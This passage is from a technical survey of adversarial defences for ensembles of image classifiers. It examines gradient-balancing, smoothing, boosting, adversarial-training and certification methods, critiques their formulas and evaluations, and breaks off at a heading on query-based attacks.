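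The balancing term is the variance of the gradient lengths. Dabouei and colleagues say it equalises gradients without shrinking them, but halving every gradient also cuts the variance to a quarter. Training can therefore lower the term by making all the members smoother, or just more confident if the scores are probabilities.

Equal gradients also do not make members equally hard to fool. With two classes and probabilities as scores, a member with a margin of 4 and a margin gradient of 100 has about the same probability gradient, 1.77, as a member with a margin of 1 and a margin gradient of 9. The balancing term treats them as equal, yet fooling the first takes an input change of 0.04 and fooling the second takes 0.11.

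### A balancing term with the wrong sign

The Negative Correlation Ensemble, the defence by Luo and colleagues that aims for balanced gradient sizes, also has a term for size and a term for direction. It uses the gradients of the members' losses. For member $i$, the printed size term is the left-hand side of

$$\frac{1}{\bar n^2}\,(n_i-\bar n)\sum_{j\neq i}(n_j-\bar n) \;=\; -\frac{(n_i-\bar n)^2}{\bar n^2}$$

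The two sides are equal because deviations from an average sum to zero, so the other members' deviations add up to $-(n_i-\bar n)$. The full loss averages this term over the members, multiplies it by a positive weight (0.02 for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and 0.04 for CIFAR-10) and adds it to the classification loss. Training minimises the total, so the added term pushes the lengths apart. Apart from the division by $\bar n^2$, the averaged term is the negative of GPMR's balancing term.

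Gradient lengths of 2, 2 and 2 give an average term of 0, lengths of 1, 2 and 3 give −0.17, and lengths of 0.1, 0.1 and 5.8 give −1.8. The lowest possible value for three members is −2, when one member has all the gradient. The printed formula therefore favours the imbalance the method is supposed to remove. The reward for imbalance is small, at most 0.08 for three members on CIFAR-10.

A misprint probably doesn't explain this, because Luo and colleagues also describe the effect in words, saying that a gradient shorter than average gets shorter and a longer one gets longer. Their formula follows negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao introduced in 1999 to make the members of an ensemble learn different things. It would balance the gradients only if the training code used the opposite sign. Luo and colleagues also argue that no member can keep a small gradient on every input, so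 the steep member will vary between inputs. But an attacker works on one input at a time and needs only the member that is steep on that input.

The direction term for member $i$ is

$$\cos(g_i,\bar g)\sum_{j\ne i}\cos(g_j,\bar g)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. Cosines are not deviations from an average, so this term does not collapse in the same way. It has a different problem, which appears when one works out its average for three gradients of equal length.

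| Arrangement of three equal gradients | Average direction term |
|---|---|
| All parallel | 2 |
| All at right angles | 0.67 |
| Close to 120° apart | between −0.5 and 0 |
| Two identical, the third opposite | −0.67 |

Training for the lowest value would make two members respond identically and the third respond in the opposite way. If the first two also have equal margins, a change that fools one fools the other, giving the attacker a majority. GPMR's direction term is correctly lowest at 120°.

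### How well did the balanced ensembles resist attack?

Dabouei and colleagues tested GPMR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the range of their CIFAR-10 results for three ResNet-20 networks under three attacks: PGD, BIM (much the same attack without a random start) and MIM (a version with momentum).

| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 17–24% | 7–8% |
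| ADP | 93.2% | 44–55% | 32–34% |
| GAL | 90.8% | 34–48% | 22–29% |
| GPMR | 92.8% | 55–67% | 46–52% |

Each attack used ten steps of size $\varepsilon/10$, the same settings that made ADP look strong in its designers' test, so the accuracies in the table are probably far too high.

The comparison with adversarial training supports the same conclusion. At a perturbation size of 0.02, a ResNet-20 defence trained on PGD attacks kept only 25% to 34% accuracy in Dabouei and colleagues' test, well below GPMR alone, whereas adversarial training had done much better than diversity training under Yang and colleagues' longer attacks. Adding GPMR to the PGD training raised accuracy to between 58% and 69%, but the low starting point makes that gain hard to interpret.

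Dabouei and colleagues also measured the smallest change that DeepFool needed to fool the ensemble, relative to the change that fooled the most robust single member. With four members, the ratio was 2.75 on MNIST, 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100. DeepFool follows gradients, and GPMR trains the members' gradients to cancel, so some of the increase may come from DeepFool failing to find smaller changes that would work. To rule this out, they tested GPMR with random Gaussian noise instead of an attack. It did better than an ordinary ensemble on the noisy images, but random noise seldom produces the particular changes that an attacker would search for.

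The method detected attacks well. On CIFAR-10, the spread of the members' probabilities separated unaltered images from PGD attacks with a score of 98.5 out of 100, compared with 97.0 for ADP and 93.2 for GAL. These attacks were designed only to change the answer. An attacker who knew about the detection method could also try to keep the members in agreement, as He and colleagues did when they broke earlier detectors.

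Luo and colleagues later retested GPMR alongside their own method and got the opposite result. They attacked twelve CIFAR-10 ensembles of each kind in eight ways, and the GPMR ensembles were less accurate than the ordinarily trained ones in 95 of the 96 comparisons. The next table shows one of their three-member ensembles.

| Attack and budget | Ordinary | GAL | GPMR | Negative Correlation Ensemble |
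|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.01 | 56.6% | 57.1% | 49.6% | 64.7% |
| PGD, 0.02 | 43.1% | 21.2% | 34.6% | 53.1% |
| Momentum attack, 0.03 | 20.7% | 1.3% | 15.3% | 30.0% |

These attacks were even weaker. An ordinary ensemble should not keep 43% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.02. Training on noisy copies of the images may have helped slightly, but PGD's settings are a more likely cause. Its step size equalled the maximum perturbation, so each pixel could only jump between its original value and the edge of the allowed range.

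A stranger result comes from FashionMNIST, where a three-member Negative Correlation Ensemble classified 84.3% of unaltered images correctly and 89.9% of attacked ones. Either the attack made the images easier to classify, or the second figure counts only images that the ensemble originally got right, in which case the method's true robust accuracies are lower than the printed ones. Luo and colleagues also chose the weights of their two terms using results under these same attacks, but ran GAL and GPMR with fixed settings. They do not report the members' gradient lengths, so their results do not show whether the gradients became more or less balanced.

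| Method | Attacks used by its designers |
|---|---|
| GPMR | One-step attack, BIM, PGD, MIM, C&W, EAD (similar to C&W, with an added $\ell_1$ penalty), JSMA (which changes a few pixels), DeepFool, random noise |
| Negative Correlation Ensemble | One-step attack, BIM, PGD, momentum attack |

None of these attacks was designed for ensembles. MORA would be a natural test.

### Smoothing every member

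Instead of balancing the members' gradients, a designer can make every member less sensitive to small changes in its input, as gradient penalties do for single models. However, *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) reports that this makes an adversarial example that fools one member more likely to fool the others.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues control a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. They clip each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input, to a chosen value, usually 1. In a chain of layers, the product of these norms is an upper limit on the whole network's constant. As they lowered the chosen value for ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks, each member became more robust, but a larger share of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled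 another.

Their explanation rests on an inequality. If two models' losses have Lipschitz constant $L$, then on adversarial examples of size $\varepsilon$ made on one of them, the average losses of the two models differ by at most

$$2L\varepsilon + \text{the difference on unaltered inputs}$$

A smaller $L$ forces the two models to behave more alike on attacked inputs. The inequality does not prove that transfer increases, because the two average losses can also be close when the attacks fool neither model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore call the link a conjecture and rely on the experiments. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) repeats the claim in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a work on making a model forget training data, where transfer from a model to its retrained copy is useful. This is not independent confirmation, since it comes from the same researcher.

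The remedy, layer-wise orthogonalisation (LOTOS), makes corresponding layers of different members sensitive to different directions. Let $A$ and $B$ be the same layer in two members, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the directions that each stretches most. Training adds the penalty

$$\max(0,\ \|A v_B\|-a)+\max(0,\ \|B v_A\|-a)$$

where $a$ is the largest length allowed, 0.8 in the main experiments. Suppose $A$ stretches one direction by 1 and another by 0.2. If $B$ is also most sensitive to the first direction, $\|Av_B\|$ is 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.2. If $B$ is most sensitive to the other direction, $\|Av_B\|$ is 0.2 and adds nothing to the penalty.

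Penalising only the top direction of each layer seems to be enough, since using up to 15 directions reduced transfer by less than one further percentage point. Penalising only the first layer worked about as well as penalising all of them, so LOTOS can also combine networks of different designs. The penalty adds little training time. For three ResNet-18 networks, one pass through the training data took 33 seconds with ordinary training, 75 with clipping and 79 with clipping and LOTOS.

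### Does the extra transfer cancel the benefit?

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested whole ensembles on adversarial images made by running 50 steps of PGD on separately trained surrogate models. They used white-box attacks only to measure transfer between single members, so their results do not show how well a LOTOS ensemble would withstand an attacker who knows its members. Their accuracy figures count only images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack.

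The first comparison varied the number of members on CIFAR-10.

| Training | One network | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Clipped | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Clipped, with LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Extra members barely helped either the clipped ensemble or the ordinary one, so this comparison alone does not show that smoothing harms an ensemble. Each figure averages the results of attacks made using ordinary surrogates and clipped ones, and the difference between those two kinds of attack is more informative.

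| Surrogate used by the attacker | Ordinary ensemble | Clipped ensemble | Clipped, with LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.3% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| Clipped to 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| Clipped to 1.2 | 13.2% | 15.9% | 22.9% |
| Clipped to 1.0 | 13.6% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Clipped to 0.8 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 18.5% |

Clipping doubled accuracy when the attacker used an ordinary surrogate. When the surrogate was clipped to 1.0, like the ensemble's members, the benefit shrank to 0.3 points, and with the smoothest surrogate the clipped ensemble did worse than the ordinary one. These results are the clearest numerical evidence for the side effect. They also mean the averages in the previous table are too favourable, since an attacker would choose the surrogate that works best. Against that attacker, accuracy is 12.9% for the clipped ensemble, 18.5% for LOTOS and 13.1% for ordinary training.

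These networks had no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values and makes clipping less exact. The gains were smaller in networks that had it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over both kinds of surrogate, was 30.3% for three ordinary ResNet-18 networks, 35.2% with clipping and 36.3% with LOTOS. Clipping therefore accounted for about five of the six points that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report for LOTOS. For adversarially trained ensembles, LOTOS raised accuracy from 60.1% to 61.7%, which is little more than the variation between runs.

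The side effect is compatible with *TRS*, which derives an upper limit on transfer that falls as the models become smoother, because the two papers measure transfer differently. *TRS* bounds the chance that an attack fools both models, while *LOTOS* measures how often an attack that has already fooled one model also fools the other. Suppose attacks on an ordinary member always succeed and 60% of them transfer, so 60% fool both models. If smoothing cuts the success rate to 50% and raises the transfer rate to 80%, only 40% fool both, so transfer falls by the *TRS* measure even though it rises by the *LOTOS* measure.

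Whether smoothing strengthens the ensemble depends on how much harder each member becomes to fool. If $k$ linear members have perpendicular gradients and each takes a perturbation of $\ell_2$ norm at least $c$ to fool, fooling them all at once takes at least $c\sqrt{k}$. If smoothing multiplies each member's minimum by $s$ but makes the gradients parallel, fooling them all takes only $sc$. The ensemble then gains only if $s$ exceeds $\sqrt{k}$, which is about 1.73 for three members. Real gradients rarely go from perpendicular to parallel, so a smaller improvement in each member may be enough in practice.

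In Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' tests, TRS itself had mixed results.

| Ensemble of three | Ordinary | TRS | TRS, clipped | TRS, clipped, with LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 30.8% | 35.9% | 41.5% |
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | 26.7% | 31.2% | 32.9% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 15.2% | 12.3% | 16.3% | 20.7% |
| DLA, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 24.3% |

DLA is another image network architecture. TRS alone raised the accuracy of the DLA ensembles by 4.5 and 6.7 points, but it barely changed ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lowered it on CIFAR-100. Adding clipping and LOTOS gave the highest figure in every row, though on CIFAR-100 it cut the ResNet-18 ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images from 73.3% to 67.2%. All the methods ran with default settings, so better tuning might change their ranking.

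## Do adversarial training and formal guarantees protect an ensemble better?

Adversarial training protects an ensemble better than diversity or balancing terms alone, but the benefit of the extra members is uncertain. In one comparison, a five-member ensemble outperformed a single network of similar size by about 2 percentage points under attack. A formal guarantee is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can succeed. Combining members can strengthen these guarantees, but the most exact methods work only on very small networks, and one popular design turned out to give false guarantees.

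### Whose attacks should a member train on?

An ensemble member can train on attacks against itself, as a single network would, or on attacks against the whole ensemble. In the second case, every member trains on the input change that most harms the combined output.

The two methods can produce very different training examples. An example uses the linear members A, B and C again, with margins $1+10\delta_1$, $1+2\delta_2$ and $1-1.6\delta_1$, and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3.

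| Member | Margin after an attack on that member | Margin after an attack on the averaged logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.00 | −1.92 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.52 | 1.47 |

A dominates the averaged logits, so an attack on the ensemble is almost the same as an attack on A. This attack raises C's margin, so C would train on an input easier than the original. Training on attacks against the whole ensemble focuses on the errors that change its prediction, but it can leave some members with little training against their own weaknesses. The adversarially trained version of DVERGE uses attacks on each member, while BARRE uses attacks on the whole ensemble.

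### Margin boosting

Boosting trains members one after another, and each new member concentrates on the examples its predecessors got wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended this idea to attacked inputs in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*. They define an ensemble's margin as the share of members that choose the correct class minus the share that choose the strongest rival. They aim to make the smallest margin, over all training images and all permitted changes to them, as large as possible.

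The algorithm gives a weight to every combination of an image, a wrong class $y'$ and a change $\delta$. All weights start equal, and after $t$ members they are proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{j=1}^{t}\ell_j\Big)$$

where $\ell_j$ is 1 if member $j$ answers $y'$, −1 if it answers correctly and 0 otherwise. With $\eta = 0.2$, a change that made all three existing members answer $y'$ has 3.3 times the weight of one that fooled none of them. The next member trains to do well on the weighted examples. Perdomo and Singer's reweighted attack plays the same game from the other side, by moving weight towards members that resist.

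Zhang and colleagues prove that the best ensemble classifies every attacked training image correctly if and only if, for every possible weighting, some available classifier beats random guessing by a fixed amount. They also prove that no boosting method can guarantee this under a weaker condition.

The condition does not require any classifier to be robust. Suppose three classifiers choose between two classes, and each can be fooled by some changes to an image, but no change fools more than one of them. Under any weighting of the changes, at least one classifier errs on no more than a third of the total weight, so the condition holds, and a majority vote of the three is always right. RobBoost, an earlier boosting method, requires a single classifier that withstands all the changes, so its guarantee does not apply to this example.

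The theory is much less informative about a practical ensemble. The upper bound on the gap between the algorithm's margin and the best possible margin shrinks with the square root of the number of members, but it starts very large because an image has thousands of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the printed formula gives a useful guarantee only with about 160 million members or more.

Nobody can keep weights for every possible change to an image either, so the version for neural networks, MRBoost, replaces them with PGD. It attacks the summed logits of all the members so far, including the new one, and updates only the new one. It also adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss,

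$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + L_{\text{CE}}(-f(x), y')$$

which pushes down the logit of the wrong class $y'$ while the first term pushes up the correct one.

The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-18 networks trained jointly as one | 82.6% | 51.7% |
| One ResNet-152 | 82.7% | 52.3% |
| RobBoost, five ResNet-18 networks | 82.8% | 53.3% |
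| MRBoost, first member only | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| MRBoost, five ResNet-18 networks | 86.2% | 54.4% |

MRBoost scores 2.1 points higher than the ResNet-152 under attack and 3.5 points higher on unaltered images. The two have similar numbers of parameters, but the comparison does not equalise the computation used to train them. As printed, the algorithm attacks one network in the first round, two in the second and so on. Five rounds therefore take about three times as many network passes for attacks as joint training does over the same number of epochs. Zhang and colleagues state that longer training would not have improved the large networks.

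The new loss probably explains part of the lead. It raised a single ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 50.95% to 51.86%, whereas the large networks used ordinary adversarial training. The ensembles also faced no attack stronger than PGD. When Zhang and colleagues tested single networks with AutoAttack, accuracy was usually 3 to 5 points lower than under PGD, and for one training method it was 15 to 18 points lower. A 2-point lead under PGD could therefore disappear under a stronger attack.

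### iGAT: giving hard examples to the members that can learn them

In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) tried to explain why combining networks should help. Their theorem concerns ambiguous pairs, each made up of two similar inputs from different classes. A network with a smooth response tends to put both in the same class.

Suppose the first of two inputs belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2. One member predicts class 1 for both, with a probability of 0.7 on the first and 0.55 on the second. Another predicts class 2 for both, with a probability of 0.55 on the first and 0.7 on the second. Each member gets one input right, but their average gives the correct class 0.575 on both. Deng and Mu prove that two networks have a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than one, whether the ensemble averages their probabilities or takes the larger.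 One condition is that each network is confidently right on one input and narrowly wrong on the other at least 42.5% of the time.

The proof covers two multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks) and a fixed set of inputs. It does not cover an attacker who searches for an input that fools both networks. It also compares the pair only with one of its members, not with a single network twice the size.

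The training method that Deng and Mu built on this theory is interactive global adversarial training, or iGAT. It starts with members that an existing defence has trained and then continues their training in three steps:

1. Attack the combined output with PGD.
2. Assign each attacked image to one member, usually one that already gives the correct class a high probability.
3. Train the members on their assigned images, with an extra penalty when the ensemble is wrong.

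For each image, iGAT ranks the $N$ members by the probability they assign to the correct class. The member ranked $r$ receives the image with probability $2^{N-r}/(2^N-1)$. With eight members, this is 50% for the first, 25% for the second and 0.4% for the last. Deng and Mu reason that a member improves most on examples it already nearly classifies correctly.

The extra penalty targets the worst prediction in the ensemble. With $p_{m,k}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives class $k$, it is

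$$-\log\Big(1 - \max_{m,k}\, p_{m,k}(x)\Big)$$

and applies only to inputs that the ensemble gets wrong. Deng and Mu describe it as lowering the highest probability that any member gives to a wrong class. The printed maximum covers every class, however, including the correct one. If three members give the correct class 0.95, 0.2 and 0.2, the ensemble is wrong, and the formula penalises the one member that is right.

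Deng and Mu tested the parts of iGAT on members first trained with ADP. Under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 46.3% accuracy, compared with 42.3% without the penalty. Assigning hard examples to random members gave 42.6% accuracy, and favouring the worst members gave 41.3%. Assigning hard examples according to what each member can learn therefore worked better than concentrating them on the weakest.

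The full results are for ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks that average probabilities. SoE relies on the most confident member for each input, and CLDL makes the members' predictions and gradients differ.

| Starting defence | PGD: before | PGD: after iGAT | AutoAttack: before | AutoAttack: after iGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 39.6% | 46.3% | 35.5% | 40.4% |
| DVERGE | 41.4% | 42.5% | 39.2% | 39.5% |
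| SoE | 38.5% | 40.6% | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| CLDL | 45.3% | 45.5% | 37.0% | 37.1% |

Deng and Mu claim improvements of up to 17%, a relative figure based on ADP's 6.6-point rise in accuracy under PGD. Under AutoAttack, the gains range from 0.1 to 4.8 points, but on CIFAR-100 iGAT lowered CLDL's accuracy from 15.5% to 14.4%. The starting ensembles must have included adversarial training, because without it ADP's accuracy falls to zero even at a perturbation size of 0.02.

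Deng and Mu's main results don't include a single network for comparison, but earlier tests by other groups suggest that iGAT's advantage over one would be small. Dbouk and Shanbhag's single adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 45.7% accuracy under PGD at the same budget, almost as much as the best of these eight-member ensembles. In the DVERGE experiments, an ordinary adversarially trained ensemble of eight kept 48.9% at 0.03. That ensemble was less accurate on unaltered images (79.4%, compared with 85.0% for iGAT with ADP), so iGAT may have traded some robustness for accuracy.

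### Training hardest where the other members disagree

*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces Collaborative Ensemble Adversarial Training (CEAT). The method attacks the ensemble's averaged probabilities and trains each member with extra weight on images where the other members disagree, because that member's answer is likely to decide the outcome. For example, in a three-member ensemble with two classes, if two members give the correct class 0.9 and 0.3, the ensemble is right only when the third gives it more than 0.3. If both give it 0.9, the ensemble is right whatever the third member does.

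Let $h_b$ and $h_c$ be the probabilities that members $b$ and $c$ give the correct class, and let $\tilde x$ be the attacked version of image $x$. Member $a$ then trains to minimise

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f_a(\tilde x), y) + \mu\, e^{\mu|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}\,\|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\|^2 + \lambda\, e^{\lambda|h_b(x)-h_c(x)|}\,\|f_a(x)-y\|^2$$

The second term penalises changes the attack makes to the member's output, and the third protects accuracy on unaltered images. At $\mu = 5$, a disagreement of 0.6 multiplies the second term by about 20. But disagreement doesn't always show when a member's answer matters. If $b$ and $c$ both assign 0.5 to the correct class, member $a$ alone decides the answer, yet the image gets no extra weight.

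With perturbations of up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks trained with CEAT kept 59.3% accuracy under PGD and 51.8% under AutoAttack. The best competing method, FASTEN, kept 51.4% and 47.7%. Using three networks of different depths, or four identical ones, raised CEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack to about 53%.

Most of the lead under PGD came from parts of the training other than the weighting. An ensemble trained on attacks against the whole ensemble, with a separate optimiser for each member and none of CEAT's extra terms, kept 56.4%. Adding the extra terms without the weighting raised this to 58.4%, and the weighting added another 0.8 points. The separate optimisers may matter because each member updates its parameters from its own loss.

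Two details suggest the PGD figure is too high. As $\mu$ rises, accuracy improves under PGD but falls slightly under AutoAttack, which is a sign of gradient masking. The ensemble also averages probabilities, the case in which MORA found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. Li and colleagues did not test CEAT against MORA.

### Would one large network do as well?

None of the three methods has been compared with a single adversarially trained network that uses the same amount of compute. The closest substitute is to compare their CIFAR-10 results with those of the single WideResNet-34-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues tested at about the same budget.

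| Classifier | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRBoost, five ResNet-18 | 86.2% | 54.4% | not reported |
| iGAT with ADP, eight ResNet-20 | 85.0% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| CEAT, three ResNet-20 | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| One WideResNet, adversarial training | 86.3% | 54.1% | 50.1% |
| One WideResNet, AWP with the margin-boosting loss | 85.0% | 58.4% | 54.7% |

AWP is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. The single network trained this way had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in the table. It is far larger than three or eight ResNet-20 networks, so those ensembles would still be attractive if computing power were scarce. CEAT's result is surprising because its three very small networks appear to withstand AutoAttack better than a large one with standard adversarial training. That result would need to be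 tested independently before anyone relied on it.

### What a proof can guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no change to an input up to a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter a classifier's answer. Weak proofs underestimate a classifier's robustness, whereas tests with weak attacks overestimate it.

Suppose five members classify an input correctly, with certified radii of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Under any change of size up to 0.5, the first three keep their answers and form a majority even if the two weak members change theirs, so the vote has a certified radius of at least 0.5. The attacker may need a change much larger than 0.5, because the same change has to fool the third member and both weak members.

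If the system instead rejects any input on which the members disagree, it cannot accept a wrong answer until the change exceeds 0.9. But the attacker may be able to force a rejection with a change only slightly larger than 0.1.

Averaging gives a weak member more influence. Let member $m$ have a margin $\mu_m$ and a Lipschitz constant $L_m$, so that a change of size $r$ lowers its margin by at most $L_m r$. With two classes, the ensemble stays right as long as the sum of the margins is positive, which gives a safe radius of

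$$\frac{\sum_m \mu_m}{\sum_m L_m}$$

An average of four members, each with a margin of 1 and a constant of 1, has a safe radius of 4/4 = 1.0. Adding a fifth member with a margin of 1 and a constant of 16 cuts it to 5/20 = 0.25. A vote of the same five would keep the radius at 1.0. Dividing the fifth member's logits by 16 before averaging shrinks both its margin and its constant, which raises the radius from 0.25 to 0.81.

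The formula gives a weighted average of the members' own safe radii, with their Lipschitz constants as weights. The steep member has 80% of the weight and the smallest radius. Because the result is an average, this kind of proof can never give an averaged ensemble a larger radius than its best member has on the same input. The ensemble can still have more certified inputs than any one member if different members are best on different inputs. The smallest change that fools the ensemble may be larger than this radius, because the formula assumes that one change harms every member as much as possible.

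*Boosting Certified ℓ_∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* uses only members with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so no member can dominate in this way. It reports a significant improvement for small networks.

### Certifying the members together

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, trained MNIST networks to protect different digits. In the five-member ensemble, for example, one network learned to protect images of 0 and 5, and another those of 1 and 6. Jonas and Evans joined the networks into one, with a final layer that averages the logits, and applied a certification method designed for single networks. The method draws a larger, flat-sided region around all the outputs the network could produce within the budget. If the whole region gives the correct answer, so does the network.

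The table shows their results for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1.

| Classifier | Certified, averaged logits | Certified, unanimous answer required | Unaltered images rejected under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, protecting all digits | 72.7% | – | – |
| Two networks | 78.1% | 77.3% | 6.0% |
| Five networks | 85.3% | 84.1% | 8.1% |
| Ten networks | 85.6% | 85.4% | 9.7% |

The last five networks added only 0.3 points to the averaged ensemble. The single network had the same design as one member, so the ensembles used up to ten times as much computation. A single network that used the same amount might have closed some of the gap.

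The unanimous figures come from certifying each member separately and checking whether at least one is safe. They are slightly too low, because a certificate for the averaged logits also guarantees that the members will not all agree on a wrong answer, as Jonas and Evans prove. If all the members chose the same wrong answer, the average would choose it too.

Separate certificates failed almost completely for a five-member majority vote because each member was trained to protect only some digits. The network that protected 0 and 5 had certificates for 88.0% of those digits but only 16.7% of all images. Since 0 and 5 make up about a fifth of the data, it had almost no certificates for other digits. A typical image therefore had one certified member, but the vote needed three. Members trained to protect every digit would suit a vote better.

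The choice of specialisation also mattered. A two-member ensemble reached only 35.6% certified accuracy when its networks were trained to resist attacks aimed at certain wrong answers, instead of attacks on certain digits.

Jonas and Evans also used an exact solver on two very small networks and 100 digits. The averaged ensemble had more certified digits than either network alone at every $\ell_1$ distance they tried. The solver was too slow for deeper or more robust networks, so they used the approximate method for everything else.

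### What solvers have proved

Gross and colleagues used exact search to prove ensembles safe, but only for tiny budgets. With three networks that distinguished 7 from 8 in images of 6 × 6 pixels, the proof took 4 seconds for an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.1. With three traffic-sign networks and two candidate attacks, the solver finished in 17 seconds at a budget of 0.01 but reached the two-hour limit at 0.1. A second kind of solver, which works with logical formulas, did not complete a proof for any safe ensemble.

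These proofs also establish only a weak property. In most cases, the solver proved only that no attack could fool all the networks on all four test images, so an attack might still fool every network on three of them.

If the attacker can choose at random between several attacks, a complete proof may have to consider many of them. Gross and colleagues show that considering $(n+1)^k$ attacks is always enough for $n$ images and $k$ networks, which is 125 for four images and three networks. In one of their tests, the solver ruled out a 90% error rate only for mixtures of two attacks, so a larger mixture might have reached it.

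### Smoothed ensembles

Randomised smoothing provides guarantees for much larger networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the classifier gives the correct class with probability $p_A$ under the noise, and no other class with probability above $p_B$, the smoothed classifier has a certified $\ell_2$ radius of

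$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee is statistical, since $p_A$ and $p_B$ are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies.

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2022), Horváth and colleagues average several networks before smoothing them. Noise makes a network's margin fluctuate, and averaging reduces the fluctuations that members do not share. Suppose there are two classes and each member's margin under noise is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. One member is then right 84% of the time and has a certified radius of $\sigma$. If the correlation between any two members' margins is 0.5, the average of ten has a standard deviation of 0.74, so it is right 91% of the time and its certified radius is $1.35\,\sigma$.

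Running one network on more noisy copies cannot produce the same gain, because it improves the estimate of $p_A$ without changing $p_A$. In this example, certification takes the same computation for one network with 10,000 copies as for ten networks with 1,000 copies each. At 99.9% confidence, the certified radius is about $0.95\,\sigma$ for the single network and $1.2\,\sigma$ for the ensemble, though the ensemble requires training ten networks. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* likewise reports much larger radii from averaging than from extra copies. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) describes the gains as distinct even when the members differ only in their random starting points.

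By contrast, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) were surprised to find in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* that standard ensembles improve certified robustness only marginally, although these ensembles look stronger than single models under attack. This result is compatible with the earlier finding if the members' fluctuations are similar enough. With three members whose fluctuations have a correlation of 0.9, the radius in the example grows by only 3.5%.

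Yang, Li and colleagues therefore trained the members to differ, and report higher certified $\ell_2$ robustness than earlier single models and ensembles on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Diversity may be more useful here than in the white-box tests of ADP and GAL, since certified robustness does not depend on whether a particular attack fails.

Other work changes how the ensemble combines its members. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020) gives different weights to networks that are already trained. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) derives weights from theory and lets them vary with the input. It reports better accuracy and robustness whether the members were trained with one method or several. To reduce computation, the multi-head method replaces separate networks with one network that has several output branches.

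### When certified members do not make a certified ensemble

A cascade consults certified models in a fixed order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate. It needs only the models' answers and certificates, not their parameters. It appears to increase the share of inputs with a correct, certified answer, since a later model can answer when an earlier one has no certificate. But Mangal and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's own guarantee is false, because its answer can change within the radius it certifies.

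In a simple example, inputs lie on a line, the certified radius is 1, and there are two models. The original input is 0, and its correct class is 1. The first model predicts class 1 to the left of −0.5 and class 2 to the right. The second predicts class 1 everywhere nearby.

- At 0, the first model answers class 2, but its boundary is only 0.5 away, so it has no certificate. The second model has one, and the cascade returns class 1 as a certified answer.
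- At 0.8, the first model's boundary is 1.3 away. It now has a certificate for class 2, and the cascade returns class 2.

A change of 0.8 has altered an answer that the cascade certified to a distance of 1. Both models' certificates are valid, but it is wrong to assume that the second model will still be the one that answers after the input changes. An attacker can exploit this by moving the input to a point where an earlier model is confidently wrong.

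*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* compares the cascade with an equally weighted vote. A certificate based on such a vote does not have this flaw if a majority of the models are certified for the same class at the original input. Those models' predictions stay the same throughout the certified radius, and their votes still count if another model becomes certified.

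## What can an attacker do without access to the members?

Attackers who cannot see the members can still fool an undefended ensemble, often without learning which member is weak. They can use a transfer attack, in which they craft adversarial inputs against surrogate models and submit them to the ensemble, or they can query the ensemble and adjust the input based on its outputs. In a transfer attack, they learn nothing about the hidden members in advance, and success depends on how closely the surrogates resemble those members. The information they gain from queries depends on the combination rule and on how much of the result the system returns.

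### What queries reveal about the members

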